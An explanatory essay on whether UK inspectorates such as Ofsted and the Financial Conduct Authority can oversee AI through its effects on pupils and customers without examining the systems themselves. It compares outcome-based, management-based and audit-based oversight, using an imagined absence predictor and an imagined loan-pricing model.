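# Can sector inspectorates oversee AI by its effects without examining the systems themselves?

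## What does it mean to oversee AI by its effects?

A sector inspectorate is a public body that inspects or supervises organisations in one field, such as schools, finance or health, whatever technology those organisations use. As schools, banks and hospitals have bought artificial intelligence (AI) tools, inspectorates have had to decide what to examine. Several in the UK have chosen to judge AI by its effects on pupils, customers or patients, without examining the tool itself. Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, takes roughly this approach. Regulators of medical devices also require someone to examine many products before sale, and they add post-market surveillance, the collection of reports and data on a product after it goes on sale.

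An imaginary school with 1,000 pupils buys a tool for predicting absence. Every Monday the tool uses each pupil's record (past attendance, lateness, marks and joining date) to score the risk that the pupil will miss school that week. Form tutors then phone the families of the 50 pupils with the highest scores. A year later, an inspector visits the school. The school is the user organisation, the body that uses an AI tool and answers to the inspectorate. The developer is the company that built or supplied the tool, and it is often outside the inspectorate's powers.

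### Four things the inspector could examine

The inspector could check whether attendance rose, for which pupils, and whether a phone call harmed any family. These are outcomes, meaning what happens to the people the organisation serves. Effect-only oversight means judging the AI solely by outcomes, without testing the tool or reading its documentation.

The inspector could instead ask why the school bought this tool, what evidence it requested, who checks the scores, and what tutors do when they disagree with one. This is management-based oversight, which judges how an organisation chooses, checks and controls its tools without examining the software itself.

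With a login, the inspector could enter records into the tool and read the scores it returns. Auditors call this black-box access, which means they can only give the system inputs and see its outputs.

White-box access lets an auditor also examine the system's internal workings, such as the code and the weights (the numbers the system acquired in training). Outside-the-box access covers material around the system, such as its training data, documentation, the developer's internal tests and deployment records. A system audit is any examination of the AI system itself, whether the auditor tests it, inspects its internal workings or reads the records of how the developer made it.

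*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against criteria fixed beforehand. It separates auditability from explainability, since an outsider can assess a system that nobody can fully explain, provided that the documents, data trails and logs exist. It also distinguishes internal from external audits. A developer's own team carries out an internal audit, and its findings seldom reach outsiders, so a school that asks for evidence may get a summary of work it cannot check.

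An inspector who sees only a tool's effects learns less about it than a tester with black-box access. The tester can enter any pupil's record, including an invented one, and read the score the tool gives it. The inspector has only the attendance of pupils who were on the roll. The score affects attendance only through what a tutor does about it, and illness, buses and trouble at home affect attendance too. Two tools that give different scores can therefore lead to identical attendance figures, either because the tutors ignored the scores or because the tools differ only on records that no pupil at the school had.

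Suppose the tool scores recent arrivals too low because their attendance history is short. A tester who suspects this can delete the first two years of one pupil's record and see whether the score drops. But the school had perhaps fifteen recent arrivals last year, four of whom missed a lot of lessons, and nobody can tell from those four cases whether a better tool would have prompted a call. It is just as hard to tell whether a pupil with a high score who then attends all week was a false alarm or came because the tutor rang.

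On other matters the tester sees less. Testing the system doesn't show whether the tutors made the calls or whether the calls helped, while attendance figures at least reflect both. So each of the four levels doesn't necessarily include everything that can be learned at the level below.

### Rules about means, results and management

Rules can also be classified by what they require of the organisation, which is a slightly different question from what an inspector examines and has an older literature. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide an organisation's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in. Technology-based rules prescribe means, such as particular equipment or steps. Performance-based rules prescribe results, such as an emissions limit, and leave the method open. Management-based rules require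 the organisation to identify its own hazards, plan against them and keep checking, without fixing either the method or the result.

Effect-only oversight is a narrower form of performance-based regulation. Regulators often set a performance standard for a product and check it with a test, such as a crash test for a car. The test measures a result, but it also examines the product before anybody is hurt. An inspectorate that relies on effects alone does not test the AI system, so it can judge the system only by what happens once it is in use.

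Food safety shows why a regulator might turn to management-based rules. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to identify where contamination could arise in their process, set a limit at each critical point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. Inspectors could then review the plan and records, and still take their own samples. But management-based rules can be rather weak. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but not to follow it.

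Which family suits a problem depends, on their account, on how cheaply government can measure the results and on how alike the regulated organisations are, across sites and over time. Where measurement is cheap, performance rules are workable. Where organisations resemble one another and their technology is stable, government can prescribe the technology. Where neither holds, the theoretical case for management rules is strong. AI in schools plainly fails the test of likeness, since schools buy different tools for different jobs and developers keep changing them. An approved list of methods would be out of date quickly. That leaves results or management, and the choice between them turns on whether the inspectorate can measure the results that matter. (The scheme is theory with three case studies behind it, none of them about AI, so it tells us where to look rather than what we will find.)

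*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that rules about results work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance, and that the wide enthusiasm for such rules rests mostly on theory. Coglianese's shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), gives three examples. Volkswagen evaded an American emissions standard for seven years. Makers of medicine bottles met a child-resistance standard with caps that adults could not manage either, so some adults left the bottles open, and the risk of poisoning rose. The first air bag standard used a dummy the size of an average man, and air bags that met it endangered children and smaller adults. Only Volkswagen cheated; the other firms complied with standards that had left something out. The same could happen in a school that is judged only on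 its absence rate, where tutors might spend their Mondays on fifty phone calls and have less time for a pupil who attends every day but is miserable.

### The UK's choice in 2023, and what became of it

The UK based its general AI policy on how AI is used. In a 2023 white paper, the government titled one section "Regulating the use – not the technology" and promised to "regulate based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications". It said that software that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be low-risk even in critical infrastructure, and that a chatbot for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own fields: systems should be safe and reliable, they should be explainable as far as their use demands, they should treat people fairly, someone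 should be accountable for them, and people they harm should be able to challenge the result and seek a remedy. The government decided against creating a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and hinder expert bodies.

"Likely to generate" means that a regulator should estimate what a use of AI could do and set its requirements accordingly, rather than wait to see what the AI did. The white paper also left room for regulators to require regular testing of systems and to expect documentation or audits where appropriate. Regulating uses of AI therefore does not commit an inspectorate to overseeing it only by its effects, and an inspectorate that never examines the systems has made a further choice.

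The principles had no legal force at first, but the government expected to add a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to them once Parliament had time. A year later, the science and technology department (DSIT) kept the context-based approach in its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). In February 2026, when MPs and peers questioned regulators about their resources and powers, Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 UK regulators had some AI remit and that none was dedicated to AI.

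Parliamentary committees have grown impatient with this approach. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused". It objected that developers can pass liability to deployers, who are often worse placed to spot a risk, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Two days later, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson who conceded, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power of access to models. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but only with the developers' voluntary cooperation.

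In October the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. It has set no timetable for a dedicated AI Bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants common international principles first, and that the government's formal reply to the human rights committee, on 20 November, stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. So the 2023 arrangement still stands, without a general AI statute. Little has changed for the school inspector, because the Commons committee was writing about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the powers in the October clause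 would belong to central government. Any right to examine an absence predictor would have to come from somewhere else.

### The case for judging effects

Judging AI by its effects has merits that do not depend on British politics. The most obvious is that it treats all technologies alike. A pupil whom the school wrongly neglects is in the same position whether the cause was a neural network, a spreadsheet or a tired tutor, and the inspector can apply one standard to all of them without first defining AI. The organisation also cannot excuse itself by blaming the machine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem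 lay in a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. Reed and colleagues caution, however, that once regulators issue guidance and treat those who follow it more leniently, a duty to achieve an outcome weakens in practice into something like due diligence.

Outcomes also reflect the combined effect of the tool and the staff who use it. An accurate tool does nothing for attendance if tutors ignore it, while a mediocre one that prompts a kind phone call may help a good deal. An audit of the software alone would wrongly rank the accurate tool higher. However, an inspector cannot tell from a bad outcome alone whether the tool or the way staff use it needs fixing.

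Effects are also easier for an inspector to access than the system itself. Attendance figures belong to the school, so an inspector can read them without asking the developer for its code or exposing trade secrets. This is convenient, but I think it is also where the approach is least fair to the user organisation. Reed and colleagues note that knowledge of a system's risks tends to stay with whichever company in the supply chain has it, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. The school then answers for a fault it had no way of knowing about.

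Judging AI by its effects also takes less technical skill than examining the systems, which matters because the government acknowledged in 2023 that some regulators had limited capacity and access to AI expertise. An experienced inspector can recognise a well-run school without knowing how an AI model works. But inspectors still need statistical skill to tell a real change in pupil absence from the effect of an ordinary bad winter, and inspectorates may be short of that too.

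The remaining argument for regulating outcomes is that detailed process rules encourage box-ticking, where organisations produce the paperwork and do nothing more. Reed and colleagues make this complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which specifies governance and oversight procedures at length. Outcomes are harder to fake with paperwork, but as the medicine bottles example shows, organisations can satisfy a measure of results and still miss its purpose. A regulator who moves from process to outcomes therefore replaces one kind of hollow compliance with another, though perhaps a less common one.

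These merits all depend on harm showing up in the figures early enough for someone to act. A delayed harm appears long after the school, bank or hospital used the AI. A diffuse harm is too small or too thinly spread to stand out in any one organisation. A masked harm is present, but averages, staff corrections or the choice of measure hide it. When a harm does show, the inspectorate must still establish that the AI caused it, which is the problem of attribution. Good figures also go out of date because of drift, a change in a system's performance that happens when the world, its users or the system itself changes. For example, the absence predictor that did well last year may perform differently if it was updated in August.

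## What do school inspectors look at when a school uses AI?

Ofsted (2024) said in its April policy on AI that it would consider a school's use of AI by its effect on the criteria already in the inspection frameworks, and would not directly inspect the quality of AI tools. It reasoned that tools affect pupils through the way schools apply them, so school leaders are responsible for preventing harm. It expected leaders to be able to find and correct errors and bias, understand the suggestions a tool makes, consider bias against small groups before they start using it, and let staff overrule it. These are demanding expectations for a primary school, and the policy gave no method for meeting them.

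Ofsted published a fuller statement on inspection in June 2025 and updated it that October (Ofsted, 2025). Inspectors do not look at AI as a separate part of an inspection, and they do not directly evaluate the use of AI or any AI tool. They can consider how AI affects children's outcomes and experiences, but they don't have to look for it, and their reports will mention it only if it is crucial to a wider decision. Ofsted says this is not its final position. It withdrew the 2024 policy, which contained the table of expectations, in October 2025, as Forbes Solicitors noted in *Ofsted's View on The Use of AI*.

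Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026), in effect since 7 September 2026, does not require inspectors to ask whether a school uses AI. If they come across AI use, they should record how leaders chose to implement it, its impact, how the school monitors it, and what checks keep it accurate, safe and in pupils' interests. Inspectors with concerns contact Ofsted's duty desk.

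Only one of those four items is an effect. The rest concern management, and Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), written for a general audience, gives the focus as "the quality of decision-making about AI". Ofsted's approach is therefore management-based oversight with some attention to effects, and its 2024 wording no longer describes it well. This oversight starts only if an inspector happens to come across the AI, so an English school could use a dozen AI tools and never be asked about them. American meat plants, by contrast, had to write a hazard plan whether or not anybody had fallen ill.

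### Ofsted's reasons for leaving the tools alone

Ofsted says it lacks the evidence to define good use of AI. This is fair up to a point. *‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’* (2025), Ofsted's study of schools and colleges that adopted AI early, cites an analysis of 143 literature reviews which concluded that AI's effect on learning is far from settled, especially in the long term. If Ofsted graded schools against a guess about good practice, schools across England would start to follow it.

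The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to judge AI by its effects. If researchers cannot yet say whether a tutoring chatbot helps pupils learn, an inspector with two days in one school is unlikely to find out. Ofsted's argument is also limited to *good* use. Some bad results are easy to define without research, such as a summary that leaves out an allegation of abuse, or a chatbot that discusses methods of self-harm with a twelve-year-old. Somebody with a login to the system could look for those in an afternoon.

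Ofsted also compares AI software to a firewall (software that blocks unwanted network traffic). It says inspectors do not need to understand how AI software was designed, just as they do not need to understand a firewall's programming to judge a school's data security. This is a good argument against white-box access, since reading code would waste inspectors' time. It does not apply to black-box access, because inspectors can type invented pupils into an absence predictor without knowing how it works. A firewall also does much the same job in every school, whereas an absence predictor makes a separate prediction about each child and can be right about most of them while being consistently wrong about a few.

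Ofsted also uses AI, and in the 2024 policy it promised to test its own AI continually for bias and error. According to the public record, its *Survey Summarisation Tool* uses a language model to summarise survey responses from inspections and pick out possible safeguarding concerns. Ofsted has a data and insight team that can examine such a tool. Most primary schools have nobody who can, even though they are responsible for checking the AI they use.

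### Absence scores and child protection summaries

Ofsted gives two examples of how inspectors might deal with AI. In the first, a school uses AI to identify the causes of absence, and inspectors may consider how this fits into the school's approach to tackling absence.

The imaginary school with the Monday phone calls must give inspectors an up-to-date analysis of attendance for all groups of pupils by 8am on the first day of inspection, so they have figures on the outcome from the start. Suppose absence has fallen, and when the inspector asks why, the attendance lead mentions the tool. A good answer would cover how tutors use the scores and whether anyone has checked that the calls help. Inspectors may also ask whether leaders considered the risks, including bias, when they introduced the tool, and whether they have a process for spotting new ones.

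None of this would reveal that the tool scores recent arrivals too low, unless the school had already checked. An inspector who asked, "How do you know it works for pupils who joined this year?" might find this out, or at least learn that nobody knew. Attendance figures also need care, and Ofsted tells inspectors to challenge unusual patterns in the registers, including when schools change the time of registration to improve their rates.

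The second example comes from children's social care, which Ofsted also inspects. A child protection conference is a meeting where professionals and the family discuss whether a child is at risk of serious harm and needs a formal plan. Ofsted says that if a local authority uses AI to summarise these meetings, inspectors may want to understand how the authority ensures the summaries are accurate.

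That is a question about management, and waiting for an effect would make little sense. Suppose a summary omits that a violent former partner has moved back into the home. Someone might be injured six months later, or no one might be. Either way, nobody could identify the faulty summary from the authority's figures. A sensible authority would have whoever chaired the meeting check each summary against their own notes before filing it. An inspector could go further and compare five summaries with the notes, a small system audit that would require no technical skill. But Ofsted says its evaluations are not about the tool itself, and it asks only about the authority's own checks.

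### What two days in a school can show

A full inspection usually begins with a phone call on a Monday morning and a planning call of up to 90 minutes later that day. Inspectors then normally spend two days in the school, between 8am and 5pm. They return about every four years, though the law allows up to five school years from the end of the year of the last inspection. Under the framework in use since November 2025, they grade areas such as inclusion, achievement, attendance and behaviour, and leadership on a five-point scale, and judge safeguarding as met or not met.

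Inspectors gather much of their evidence by watching and talking. On "learning walks" with school leaders, they visit lessons, look at pupils' work and ask pupils about it. They speak to pupils without other adults present, meet governors and the staff responsible for safeguarding and special needs, and read surveys of parents, staff and pupils. They also examine the experience of about six or more pupils in detail. If the school has them, these must include children with a formal special needs plan, children known to social care and children who attract extra funding for disadvantage. Inspectors would include recent arrivals as a group only if leaders had already identified them as significant.

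An inspector working this way could well notice a chatbot in a lesson, or an obvious mistake in a worksheet that a teacher had generated with AI and not read. Pupils might volunteer that AI marks their essays. The inspector would not see the Monday risk scores without asking for them, and one school usually has too few results to reveal a modest harm. The list of documents that schools must provide does not include any record of the AI tools they use.

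Ofsted also tells inspectors to "avoid auditing paperwork" and to evaluate what leaders understand from their own analysis. This spares teachers a lot of work, but inspectors can know little more than the school does about how an AI tool affects pupils. A school could also buy an absence predictor a month after an inspection and use it for nearly four years, through any number of updates, before the next inspection.

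Ofsted often judges a school's decisions without judging its supplier. When a school has had help from an outside body, inspectors must not evaluate the quality of that help, only what the school did and what resulted. Ofsted makes an exception for alternative provision, where a school sends pupils to be taught elsewhere. Inspectors examine the checks that leaders made before placing a pupil, and plan visits to a sample of providers, starting with unregistered ones. So Ofsted already has a working model for checking beyond a school's own assurances when the risk to children is high enough. Visiting an AI developer would be much harder, and one developer may serve thousands of schools, which suggests that a central body should do it once and share the result.

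Inspectors may not welcome an extra task. *New Ofsted framework has increased workload, say inspectors* (Chantler-Hicks, December 2026) reported that three in five full-time inspectors felt the new-style inspections had increased the burden on them, though around half thought inspection quality had improved.

Two inspectors might visit two schools that use the same faulty tool and each find something slightly odd. Ofsted has no dependable way to connect the two cases, because neither inspector has to ask which tools the school uses and, under the rule about reports, neither report will normally mention AI. The duty desk might connect them, but only if both inspectors were worried enough to call.

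### What the early adopters knew about their own results

Inspectors may depend on how much schools know about their AI. The best evidence of this knowledge is the early-adopter study, which the Department for Education (DfE), the ministry responsible for schools in England, commissioned from Ofsted. In January and February 2025, three inspectors conducted 21 online interviews of 90 minutes each with leaders from five primary schools, three secondary schools, a pupil referral unit (for pupils who cannot attend a mainstream school), four further education colleges, three independent schools and five groups that run several schools or colleges. Ofsted chose these institutions because they had adopted generative AI, which produces text or images, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers did not set out to measure the impact of AI or the quality of any tool, and they did not interview classroom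 teachers or pupils as separate groups.

These schools were enthusiastic about AI and in many ways careful with it. Most had an "AI champion", often a teacher, who tried out tools and won over colleagues. Two had committees that assessed tools for data protection and teaching value before approving them. Several leaders revised their AI policies every term or more often. One head teacher held a "pre-mortem", in which senior staff imagined that the project had failed and worked backwards to possible reasons, such as pupils copying answers into their homework.

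They knew much less about results. Very few had decided what would count as success beyond the pilot stage. Most relied on feedback from staff and pupils, or counted how often people used a tool. Some gave pupils short quizzes, but the researchers point out that a better score may be due more to prior knowledge or the teaching than to the AI. One leader had avoided hard measures for fear of discouraging staff from experimenting. A primary head who used a chatbot with pupils said it wasn't really possible to measure how much it had improved learning.

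The researchers cited a trial in which ChatGPT cut the time teachers spent on planning by 31%, or about 25 minutes a week. They were less sure about the effects on pupils. They worried that if staff used AI to adapt every text to a pupil's current reading age, the pupil might manage each lesson comfortably and still fall further behind the class.

Most of the 21 schools had not measured what AI did for their pupils, although as enthusiasts they were the most likely to have done so. The sample cannot show what most schools do, but its bias strengthens this finding. An inspector who asks an ordinary school about impact will probably hear that staff like the tool.

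### Who examines the products?

The Department for Education has written standards for AI products, aimed mainly at developers and suppliers. It first issued them in January 2025, five months before Ofsted said it lacked the evidence to define good use. The current version, *Generative AI* (2026), covers topics including filtering harmful content, security, privacy and testing each new version before release. In January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

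Under the new sections, a product for learners should by default begin with hints and show the full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should record how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them, and report this to teachers. It should not flatter pupils or use phrases such as "I think", which might suggest it is a person. It should have time limits and alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs of distress. Developers should also publish a plan for monitoring the product's effect on children's development, including what they will measure and when they will review it.

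An outsider with black-box access could test many of these points, for example by asking a maths tutor for the answer to question four and seeing whether it gives it. But the department makes suppliers responsible for assuring that products meet the standards, and it names no body to check them. Suppliers have so far declared their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), whose platform has over 380,000 educators as users, published a table showing how it meets each standard and noted that two of its executives had helped the department refine the standards. Oak National Academy, which built a lesson assistant with the department's funding, made a similar declaration in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*. Both declarations may be right, but schools have no independent results to check them against.

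Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees online safety duties that apply to some generative AI services, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of personal data. Neither is responsible for checking whether an AI maths tutor gives away the answers. The DfE also funds an EdTech Evidence Board, led by the Chartered College of Teaching, to evaluate evidence about products' effectiveness, ethics and data protection. This is closer to a system audit, specifically one with outside-the-box access, but the developers supply the evidence. The University of Oxford is working with the department on a resource about what the standards mean in practice, and its *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples. The standards would be difficult to enforce strictly until their practical meaning is clearer.

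The department's standards are also limited to generative AI in education, so they probably cover neither of the two examples that Ofsted chose. A conventional absence predictor is not generative, and software that summarises child protection meetings for a local authority is not really an educational product.

Where they do apply, they could help inspectors without anyone having to examine the software. A compliant chatbot would give teachers figures on how long each pupil used it and how often pupils tried to get it to do their work for them. An inspector could ask to see those figures and what the school did about them. The inspector would learn more from this, and sooner, than from exam results, but Ofsted's operating guide contains no instruction to ask.

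### Wales, and the pressure for change in England

Estyn, the Welsh inspectorate, has studied AI across the further education sector. Its report *Exploring the Potential* found growing use of generative AI but uneven practice and confidence. Estyn's *AI beginning to shape teaching, learning and support in further education colleges* reports that colleges increasingly recognise the ethical and safety issues but do not yet address them consistently in what learners experience, and that many give learners little chance to think about bias or over-reliance. These are judgements about colleges, much like the ones Ofsted makes about schools. A sector-wide study can pick up a pattern that an inspector visiting one college would take for a local quirk.

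In England, the historian Anthony Seldon and the investor Tim Bunting proposed in a September report that a school's strategy for AI should count towards its Ofsted grades, and that a poor one should lower them (Lucas, 2026, *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report*). This would close the largest gap in the present arrangement by making inspectors ask about AI at every school, but it would also reward schools for writing strategies. One college principal in the early-adopter study thought that anybody who claimed to have an AI strategy was lying, because the technology moves too fast for any plan to last. Third Space Learning, which sells an AI tutor, already advises schools in *Ofsted Inspections and AI* to keep a written record of all AI-related decisions, reviews and updates, although Ofsted does not require one.

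The day after Lucas's article, Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026) reported that the chair of the Commons Education Committee believes schools "urgently need" an AI framework. By then, Ofsted had finished its revisions for the school year. The main changes described in *What's changing in Ofsted inspections from September?* (Whittaker, 2026) concerned allergy safety, inclusion bases, mobile phones and pupils who face barriers to learning.

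Ofsted is drawing up further inspection reforms with the education secretary. In November the chief inspector, Martyn Oliver, said that some could happen "really quickly" and that others would probably wait until next September (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver*). For now, the September instructions remain in force, and inspectors do not have to ask a school whether it uses AI.

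## How does a financial regulator judge AI by customer outcomes?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how banks, insurers, lenders and investment firms in the UK treat their customers. Its position on AI sounds much like Ofsted's. The FCA calls its approach principles-based and outcomes-focused, and it does not plan extra regulations for AI because it thinks existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks. But a bank is legally required to monitor what happens to its customers and keep the evidence, whether or not a supervisor asks about AI, while a school can use AI for years without measuring its effect on pupils.

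### What firms owe their customers

The main rule is the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023. As Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, summarises it, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Duty covers four areas:

- Products and services should meet the needs of the customers they are designed for.
- The price should be fair value, meaning that it bears a reasonable relation to what the customer gets.
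- Communications should allow customers to make informed decisions in good time.
- Support should let customers actually use what they bought, including when they want to complain or leave.

Firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm. They must check whether customers are getting these outcomes, look for groups that do worse than others, and act on what they find. The board must review the evidence at least once a year. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms do this. CMS's *FCA Review* reports that it covered firms' monitoring frameworks, data and testing, and governance. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that a short list of indicators is enough for small firms, provided they can show how they identify and address harm.

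In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a performance-based rule with a management-based rule attached. The FCA sets the required result, and the firm must set up a way to measure it. A supervisor therefore starts with the firm's own figures, and much of the job is judging whether the firm measured the right things.

### One loan model, from the lender's data to the FCA

Imagine a lender that makes 10,000 personal loans a year and uses an AI model to set the interest rate on each. The model uses the applicant's credit file, income and last twelve months of bank transactions. The lender trained it to maximise profit while keeping rates under a cap. The model has learned from past applications to identify people who accept the first offer without looking elsewhere, and it charges them two percentage points more. Someone who borrows £5,000 over three years at 14% instead of 12% pays about £173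 more.

Before launch, the lender has to decide what fair value means for this loan. It can charge different customers different rates, but a higher rate reflects a real cost only if the borrower is more likely to default, not if they just don't shop around. Mills identifies this as a weak point of the Duty, since AI pricing makes it harder to tell harmless personalisation from cases where customers pay more and get nothing for it. The lender could separate the two by grouping borrowers with a similar risk of default and comparing the rates within each group.

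Once the loans are on sale, the lender collects data on rates, refusals, arrears, complaints and early repayments. Complaints will probably be of little use, because each borrower sees only one rate and doesn't know that a neighbour with the same finances paid less. The comparison within risk groups is much more useful. Suppose it shows that borrowers over 65 pay 1.2 points more than younger borrowers who are equally likely to default. Nobody has looked inside the model at this point, but to explain the gap the lender has to ask its data scientists or the developer what is causing it.

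The lender should then correct the model, work out who overpaid, compensate them and tell its board. If it does all this promptly, the FCA may only want to see the evidence.

If the lender never made the comparison, the FCA might still hear about the problem from a whistleblower or a consumer group, or notice it after asking several lenders for pricing data. It can require the lender to hand over information and order a report from a "skilled person", an independent expert whom the lender pays and who could test the model directly. If the FCA finds a breach, it can restrict new lending, seek compensation for borrowers and fine the firm.

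The FCA can get a system audit when it wants one, but it will usually want one only after customer outcomes, or complaints about them, give it a reason.

The FCA also has some indirect power over developers. Reed and colleagues point out that under its outsourcing rules, a firm must ensure that its supplier cooperates with the regulator and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises where compliance requires it. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial firms. A primary school has no comparable bargaining power over the company that sells it an absence predictor. Even banks may find it harder to get such terms for agentic AI, meaning systems that choose and take their own steps towards a goal. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about these systems, whose mistakes are difficult to predict.

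### The manager who answers for the model

The FCA can also act against individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm assigns each important area of its business to a named person, whom the FCA must approve, and a formal statement records that person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the FCA may penalise the manager if the manager did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

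At the imaginary lender, the accountable manager might be the head of lending. She would want to be able to show that she had asked who tested the model and whether anyone had compared rates between groups of customers, that somebody had the authority to switch it off, and that she acted when the figures looked odd. She does not have to understand the model's mathematics. Mills thinks personal accountability would be particularly useful if firms start racing to adopt AI. A firm may treat a fine as a cost of growth, but a manager is less likely to accept damage to her own career.

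This is a test of conduct, however. Two thousand borrowers may have overpaid even though the head of lending took every reasonable step. The FCA therefore judges the firm mainly by results and the manager by the care she took, so its regime needs guidance on how to manage an AI model carefully. That became the main subject of the argument in 2026.

### "Wait and see"

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services (HC 684), the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. More than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI by then, and the committee was not confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*.

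The committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities. It did not ask for a new AI rulebook for lenders, but it did recommend stress tests designed for AI, in which regulators and firms would rehearse a serious failure.

Many firms had a similar complaint. A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, published as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), describes them as pleased that the FCA would not write AI-specific rules but unsure how the existing ones applied in new situations. A rule about outcomes lets a lender choose its methods, but the lender may not find out whether its checks were good enough until something goes wrong.

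The regulators replied in April. The FCA promised firms further guidance and did not change its position on rules. In June its head of cross-cutting policy, Alex Smith, said that examples of good and poor practice would follow later in the year, and that the FCA was talking to firms about governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability (FOW, 2026). Since those topics included model testing, even a regulator that focuses on outcomes was interested in how firms examine their systems.

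The committee's criticism was partly fair, because an FCA supervisor who waits for bad outcomes acts only after customers have been harmed. But the Consumer Duty already required firms to anticipate foreseeable harm and look for it, even while the regulator waited. There had been no shared understanding of how much checking was enough.

### Five roles for the human

The Mills Review, published in July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework remains sound. It also discusses where that conclusion starts to weaken. It arranges uses of AI along an "autonomy spectrum" of five levels, defined by what is left for the human to do. The table applies the levels to the imaginary lender and gives Mills's judgement of how well the two main regimes work at each.

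| Human's role | What the AI does at the lender | Consumer Duty | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises bank statements when a loan officer asks | Works | Works |
| Collaborator | Works through an application with the officer | Works | Works |
| Consultant | Recommends a rate, and the officer decides | Works, though personalised terms raise questions about fair value | Works, but the officer may need to challenge the AI effectively |
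| Approver | Prepares the whole offer for the officer to authorise | Fair value, consent and understanding become harder to show | Oversight becomes more difficult |
| Observer | Sets rates within fixed limits while staff watch the results | Under pressure, since outcomes may be hard to evidence | Under pressure, since meaningful human control is hard to evidence |

Mills gives several reasons why judging AI by customer outcomes can become difficult. A customer may consent once to an AI that then makes thousands of small decisions. Harm can occur before the customer notices. Errors also become harder to trace, because models change over time and a lender may depend on a developer for parts of a system that the lender can't inspect.

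Mills also observes that customers become less comparable with one another as decisions become highly personalised. This is a more serious problem for outcome monitoring. The lender could check its loan model because it could compare borrowers of similar risk who had the same kind of loan. If the AI also varies the loan length, fees, repayment holidays and wording of the offer for each person, there may be no similar borrowers to compare. The lender would still have plenty of data, but it would struggle to say what outcome would have been fair for any one customer.

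Mills presents the upper levels mostly as a matter for the years to 2030. Yet a model that sets loan rates without a person approving each one already fits the description of the observer level, and automated credit decisions are not new. Mills would presumably answer that older models did one well-defined job and behaved predictably once in use. That is a good reason to worry less about a simple scoring formula, but it also suggests that the kind of model matters as much as the human's role. A supervisor would therefore need to know something about the kind of model involved before deciding how far to trust the outcome figures.

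The review reports that respondents wanted the existing system clarified without being changed, and that no firm argued for changing the accountability model for senior managers. This shows that firms find the regime acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the regime protects borrowers, who can't easily report a harm they can't see.

Much of this oversight also applies only to firms under the FCA's authority, which are those that carry out regulated activities. About 26% of people in the review's consumer research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and they showed little awareness that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. If a chatbot steers somebody towards an expensive loan, there may be no authorised firm with an outcome to monitor. Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of such tools within three to six months.

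### A regulator that watches continuously

Mills's most ambitious proposal is an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the FCA would use its own AI agents to supervise firms. At present, supervisors mostly read what firms send them, compare it with what they expected and ask follow-up questions. Under the proposal, firms would supply structured data much more often. AI tools would sort the submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and flag unusual results. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene. The FCA's AI would go no further than the approver level on the review's scale.

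The tools would also combine complaints, prices and Consumer Duty results from many firms in near real time, because a fault in a widely shared model may be barely detectable at each firm that uses it. For the loan model, the FCA could compare the rates older borrowers pay at forty lenders without waiting for any of the lenders to do so.

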